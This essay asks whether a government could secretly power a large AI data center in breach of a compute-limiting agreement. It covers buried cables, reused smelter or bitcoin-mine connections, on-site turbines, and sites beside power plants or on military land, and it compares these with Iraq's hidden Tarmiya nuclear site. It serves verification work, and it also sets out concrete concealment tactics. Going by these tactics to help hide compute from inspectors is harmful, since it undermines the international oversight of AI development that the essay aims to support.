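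Iraq moved the magnets from its calutrons, which enrich uranium, around by truck to hide them from inspectors, and calutron parts were still missing in September 1991, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). The wiring and cooling systems were much harder to remove. Similarly, a data center's operator could probably take out the chips in days but would need far longer to dismantle a large substation.

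Even so, inspectors could not tell from the power supply how far the work had gone. The IAEA concluded in July 1991 that Tarmiya had never operated, but Davis and Kay report that eight calutrons were operating when the bombing began.

### How far a buried cable can reach

The current Tarmiya needed follows from the formula for three-phase power. At a power factor of 1, delivering 150 MW at 30 kV takes

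I = 150,000,000 / (√3 × 30,000) ≈ 2,900 amperes

A large buried cable at that voltage can carry only about 600 to 800 amperes because soil removes heat slowly. The underground "line" must therefore have been four or five three-phase circuits side by side, or 12 to 15 cables if each carried a single phase. A spare circuit to cover the loss of one would add three more cables. The cables also need space between them because they heat each other.

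Over long distances, resistance becomes a problem. If each cable has a resistance of 0.035 ohms per kilometer, four circuits carrying 150 MW would lose about 1.5 percent of the power over 10 km and 7 percent over 50 km. Raising the voltage cuts these losses but makes another problem worse. A cable's conductor and its grounded metal screen are separated by only a few centimeters of insulation, so together they act as a capacitor. Alternating current keeps charging and discharging it, which takes up part of the cable's capacity even when the customer draws nothing. This charging current is

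I_c = 2π × f × C × (V / √3) × L

where f is the grid's frequency, C the capacitance per kilometer and L the length. For a 345 kV cable at 60 hertz with a typical capacitance of 0.2 microfarads per kilometer, it comes to about 15 amperes per kilometer. The charging current is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the useful current, so the two combine like the short sides of a right triangle:

Useful current = √(I_max² − I_c²)

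The table applies this to a cable that can carry 1,000 amperes and receives all its charging current from one end.

| Length | Charging current | Current left for the customer | Power delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 150 A | 989 A | 591 MW |
| 30 km | 450 A | 893 A | 534 MW |
| 50 km | 750 A | 661 A | 395 MW |
| 60 km | 900 A | 436 A | 260 MW |

At about 67 km, the charging current would use the cable's entire capacity, leaving none to deliver power. Engineers can go farther by adding reactors along the route to offset this current, but the reactors usually stand in fenced yards above ground. Direct current avoids the charging problem and works over hundreds of kilometers, but it needs a converter station at each end, with a warehouse-sized hall and its own large transformers. At 30 kV, the charging current is under 2 amperes per kilometer, so it would not have mattered at Tarmiya.

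A government could therefore bury the last 10 or 20 km of the lines supplying even a very large site without much technical difficulty. A 1 GW load at 345 kV draws about 1,700 amperes, which two of these circuits could carry, with a third as a spare.

The cost would not be much of a deterrent either. Burying a high-voltage line often costs five to ten times as much as building it overhead. Entergy's 58-mile Mount Olive line in Louisiana costs about $6.2 million per mile, so a buried connection of 10 miles might cost $310 million to $620 million. According to Thomas in *Bypassing the Grid*, a 2026 survey by the research company Cleanview, an AI data center can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt.

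Digging the trench leaves a visible trace for a while. Crews typically clear a strip 15 to 30 meters wide to fit their machines and the soil they dig out, which is two to three pixels across in a free Sentinel-2 image. Crops can cover the strip within a year or two, but in a forest it stays visible because the owner has to keep trees off the cables, and in a desert it can last for many years. High-voltage cable comes in lengths of about a kilometer or less, so crews also dig a larger pit at each joint. A government could disguise much of this by laying the cables under a new road.

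The grid end of a buried cable is harder to disguise, because a substation that supplies an extra 300 MW needs new circuit breakers and perhaps new transformers or incoming lines. An analyst who sees a substation grow while no new overhead line leaves it should suspect a buried one, and could then look for large buildings within about 50 km. The search area would be big, but most of the buildings in it would be too small to be candidates. Putting the data center's own transformers indoors, as builders in China and the Gulf often do anyway, would not hide the substation's growth.

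### Reusing an old connection

A closed factory may still have its substation and power lines, so a data center that moves in could start without new grid works. In September 2025 OpenAI named Lordstown, Ohio, where General Motors built cars until 2019, as a site for its Stargate data centers. A car plant typically draws tens of megawatts, enough for a small AI data center but far too little for a campus like Abilene.

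xAI ran into this limit in Memphis, where Colossus 1 occupies a former appliance factory but still needed new substations and gas turbines. An old factory can therefore hide the building much better than it hides the power supply.

Aluminum smelters are more useful to someone hiding a large load. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 to 15 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 250,000 tonnes a year draws 400 to 430 MW around the clock. A data center couldn't use the smelter's rectifiers, but it could keep the high-voltage lines and much of the switchyard. Bitcoin miners have already taken advantage of this by moving onto the land of a closed smelter in Rockdale, Texas.

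Bitcoin mines may be the best cover because they already contain thousands of computers. An average American mine, at 75 MW, could run about 40,000 H100s, or 71,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's efficiency. The largest could support several hundred thousand.

Reusing an existing connection saves little money by the standards of AI data centers. Dominion's planned connection for a 300 MW site at Slayden Creek costs only $26 million, and refitting an old hall with liquid cooling could easily cost more. But reuse is faster, and it is harder to detect because no new line appears in plans or images and the utility's meter readings may hardly change.

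A smelter secretly converted into a data center would still leave some traces. It would stop receiving alumina and shipping metal, and a missing 250,000 tonnes a year might show up in trade statistics. Its furnace halls would cool down, and new chillers would appear outside. A converted bitcoin mine might show much less evidence of the change.

The number of old connections this large is also limited. Before an agreement took effect, analysts could list every site in a country with a connection above, say, 100 MW, including closed factories and mines. They could regularly check those sites for changes. This would be much easier than searching the whole country, but it would miss connections that a government had built up beforehand for a supposedly ordinary factory.

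### Generating power on site

A data center with its own power plant may not need a high-voltage connection. Thomas identified 59 American data centers with plans for on-site power generation, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW. Developers announced 92 percent of this capacity in 2025 or later, and only about 2 GW was operating by mid-2026. xAI's two Colossus sites accounted for three-quarters of the operating capacity.

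Most of these developers expect to connect to the grid later, but some do not. The developers of two campuses, in Utah and West Virginia, have ordered a combined 6 GW of gas engines and intend to have no utility connection. Meta's 400 MW gas project in New Albany, Ohio, also has no utility connection. Epoch AI's observation that nearly all large AI sites eventually connect to the grid may therefore become less reliable. However, the two biggest off-grid projects are still unproven, and Thomas notes that nobody has run these engines at such a scale.

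On-site generation costs far more than an ordinary connection. The developer Crusoe ordered 29 turbines totaling 1.21 GW from the aircraft company Boom Supersonic for $1.25 billion, or about $1 million per megawatt. At that price, the turbines for a 300 MW site would cost about $310 million, roughly 12 times as much as the grid connection at Slayden Creek. The equipment also takes up a lot of space. The table uses Thomas's figures for the size of each unit and assumes no spares.

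| Equipment | Capacity of one unit | Units needed for 300 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Boom Supersonic turbine | 42 MW | 8 |
| GE Vernova turbine on a trailer | 35 MW | 9 |
| Jenbacher gas engine | 3.3 to 4.5 MW | 67 to 91 |
| Caterpillar gas engine | About 2 MW | 150 |
| Small modular generator | 0.45 MW | 667 |

Large turbines are fairly easy to recognize. The Federation of American Scientists points out that they have square air filters next to their exhaust stacks and stand in neat rows, all facing the same way. Small engines are harder to identify, because a row of them in containers could look much like the backup generators at any data center. An analyst might then conclude that the site ran on grid power and look for a buried cable that did not exist.

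The permit applications for Colossus 1 listed 15 turbines, but in the spring of 2025, about nine months after the first mobile generators arrived, critics of the project commissioned a flight that photographed 35. xAI then began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The turbines were easy to count once someone looked, but the location of Colossus was already well known, so the case is little evidence of whether an analyst would find such a plant at an unknown site.

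Thomas's survey has the same limitation, because it relies on permits, company filings and press releases to find projects and uses satellite images to check their progress. Air-quality permits are especially useful because they often list the exact turbine models. A government could choose not to publish such documents, and even in Ohio, a 2025 law lets developers get approval for on-site power plants in 45 days with no public notice or hearing.

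Fuel is harder to conceal. A gas turbine of this kind turns perhaps 36 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so 300 MW of output requires

300 / 0.36 = 833 MW

of fuel, or about 72 terajoules a day. A road tanker of liquefied gas holds roughly 1 terajoule. Supplying the site by road would take about 70 tankers a day, so in practice it needs a pipeline. A 30 MW site would need only seven, which could pass for deliveries to an ordinary factory.

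A new gas pipeline leaves a strip of disturbed ground much like that of a buried cable, often with valve stations along it. It can also delay the project. New Mexico blocked the pipeline for a Stargate campus that plans to generate 2.45 GW on site, and Thomas expects the campus to open late as a result. A government could avoid a long pipeline by building on a gas field or beside an existing pipeline, where an extra plant would also be less conspicuous.

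Generating power on site also makes a data center hotter. A 300 MW site with its own turbines gives off all 833 MW of its fuel's energy as heat, and the exhaust leaves the stacks at several hundred degrees Celsius. In a thermal image, a row of very hot points beside a large field of warm cooling units would be a strong sign of a data center with its own power plant.

Fuel cells would be harder to detect, since they waste less heat and have no tall stacks. They still need gas, and the leading manufacturer, Bloom Energy, makes only about 1 GW of them a year. Off-grid AI sites usually need batteries too, because the computers' power demand can change faster than an engine can respond. At Meta's planned 350 MW plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, the batteries will fill 176 containers.

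### Power plants and military land

Building next to an existing power plant avoids both the long line and the new pipeline. Power plants generate electricity at roughly 11 to 25 kV, so a data center could draw power directly from the generators without a high-voltage substation. It would have to be close to them, since 300 MW at 20 kV is about 8,700 amperes. A data hall a few kilometers away would need transformers and cables.

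The plant's capacity, which can be well over a gigawatt, limits how much power is available. The main drawback for the government is that other users lose that electricity, which matters little where capacity is idle. Davis and Kay believe Iraq could use such an electricity-intensive method of enriching uranium partly because its large hydroelectric plants stood unused much of the time.

If a data center were built beside a power plant, analysts would have more trouble noticing its power supply than the data center itself. A power plant already has transformers, cooling towers and a switchyard, so a few more would attract little attention, but a new building with hundreds of megawatts of chillers would be much harder to explain. A country also has few enough large power plants that an analyst could check the surroundings of each one several times a year.

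Building on military land also keeps people and drones away and gives a site an ordinary reason to have guards. Tarmiya had neither air defenses nor multiple fences of its own because the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. Iran's enrichment site at Fordow, near Qom, also went undiscovered for years. After Western intelligence found it, Iran claimed to have converted an existing underground site on a Revolutionary Guard base, but the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2019) concludes from captured Iranian documents that the site was part of an earlier nuclear weapons program.

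Fordow is a poor comparison for a large data center because its few thousand centrifuges use very little electricity. Most military bases need only tens of megawatts, so a substation for 300 MW would stand out more on a base than in an industrial park. An underground data center would also have to release its heat through cooling towers or large vents, or into a river.

Military land would help an operator most by delaying an inspection. In June 1991 Iraq kept inspectors out of a military compound at Abu Ghraib for three days, while they could hear heavy equipment moving inside. When they got in, the compound was empty. An operator with three days' warning could switch off a data center and remove some of its chips, but the cooling equipment and power supply would still be there.

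### How large a site could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. If a government does try, they do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. This range corresponds to about 10 to 105 MW of facility power with newer chips like those at Abilene, or about 19 to 190 MW with H100s.

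The evidence behind this is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. The figure for unconcealed sites comes only from the test of Clymer's image classifier. They describe active concealment as under-investigated and say intelligence agencies may have abilities that do not appear in open research. Judging by Tarmiya, Koopmanschap and Barten's upper figure does not seem too cautious. A 150 MW supply could run about 80,000 H100s, or 142,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's efficiency.

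A government has a good chance of powering a data center of a few tens of megawatts without distinctive grid works. It could reuse an old factory's connection, bury a cable with only one or two circuits, or run a small on-site plant on fuel delivered by tanker. It could also split a larger load among many sites of 5 to 10 MW on ordinary distribution lines, but this would require more staff and buildings and slow the connections between the chips. Finding such sites would depend mainly on chip records, informants and intercepted communications, and a search of satellite images that found nothing would be only weak evidence of compliance.

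Data centers that draw several hundred megawatts are the hardest to judge. A determined government could probably hide or disguise the dedicated grid works by building at a former smelter or an existing power plant and using short buried cables and indoor transformers. It would still have to explain several hundred megawatts of cooling equipment. An analyst would probably see the site but might mistake it for a factory or a bitcoin mine, much as analysts misread Tarmiya. Checking known large connections and power plants would be more useful than looking only for new lines.

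A gigawatt data center is very unlikely to stay hidden. It would need either a grid connection with several high-voltage circuits or about 30 trailer-mounted turbines and enough gas to run them. Either way, it would give off at least a gigawatt of heat. It would also need about 385,000 to 530,000 Nvidia chips, depending on the model. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that only about a million of the world's leading AI chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough effort to trace them, so a single hidden site would need around half of those. A government that wanted to keep such a project secret would do better to build the data center openly and lie about its purpose.
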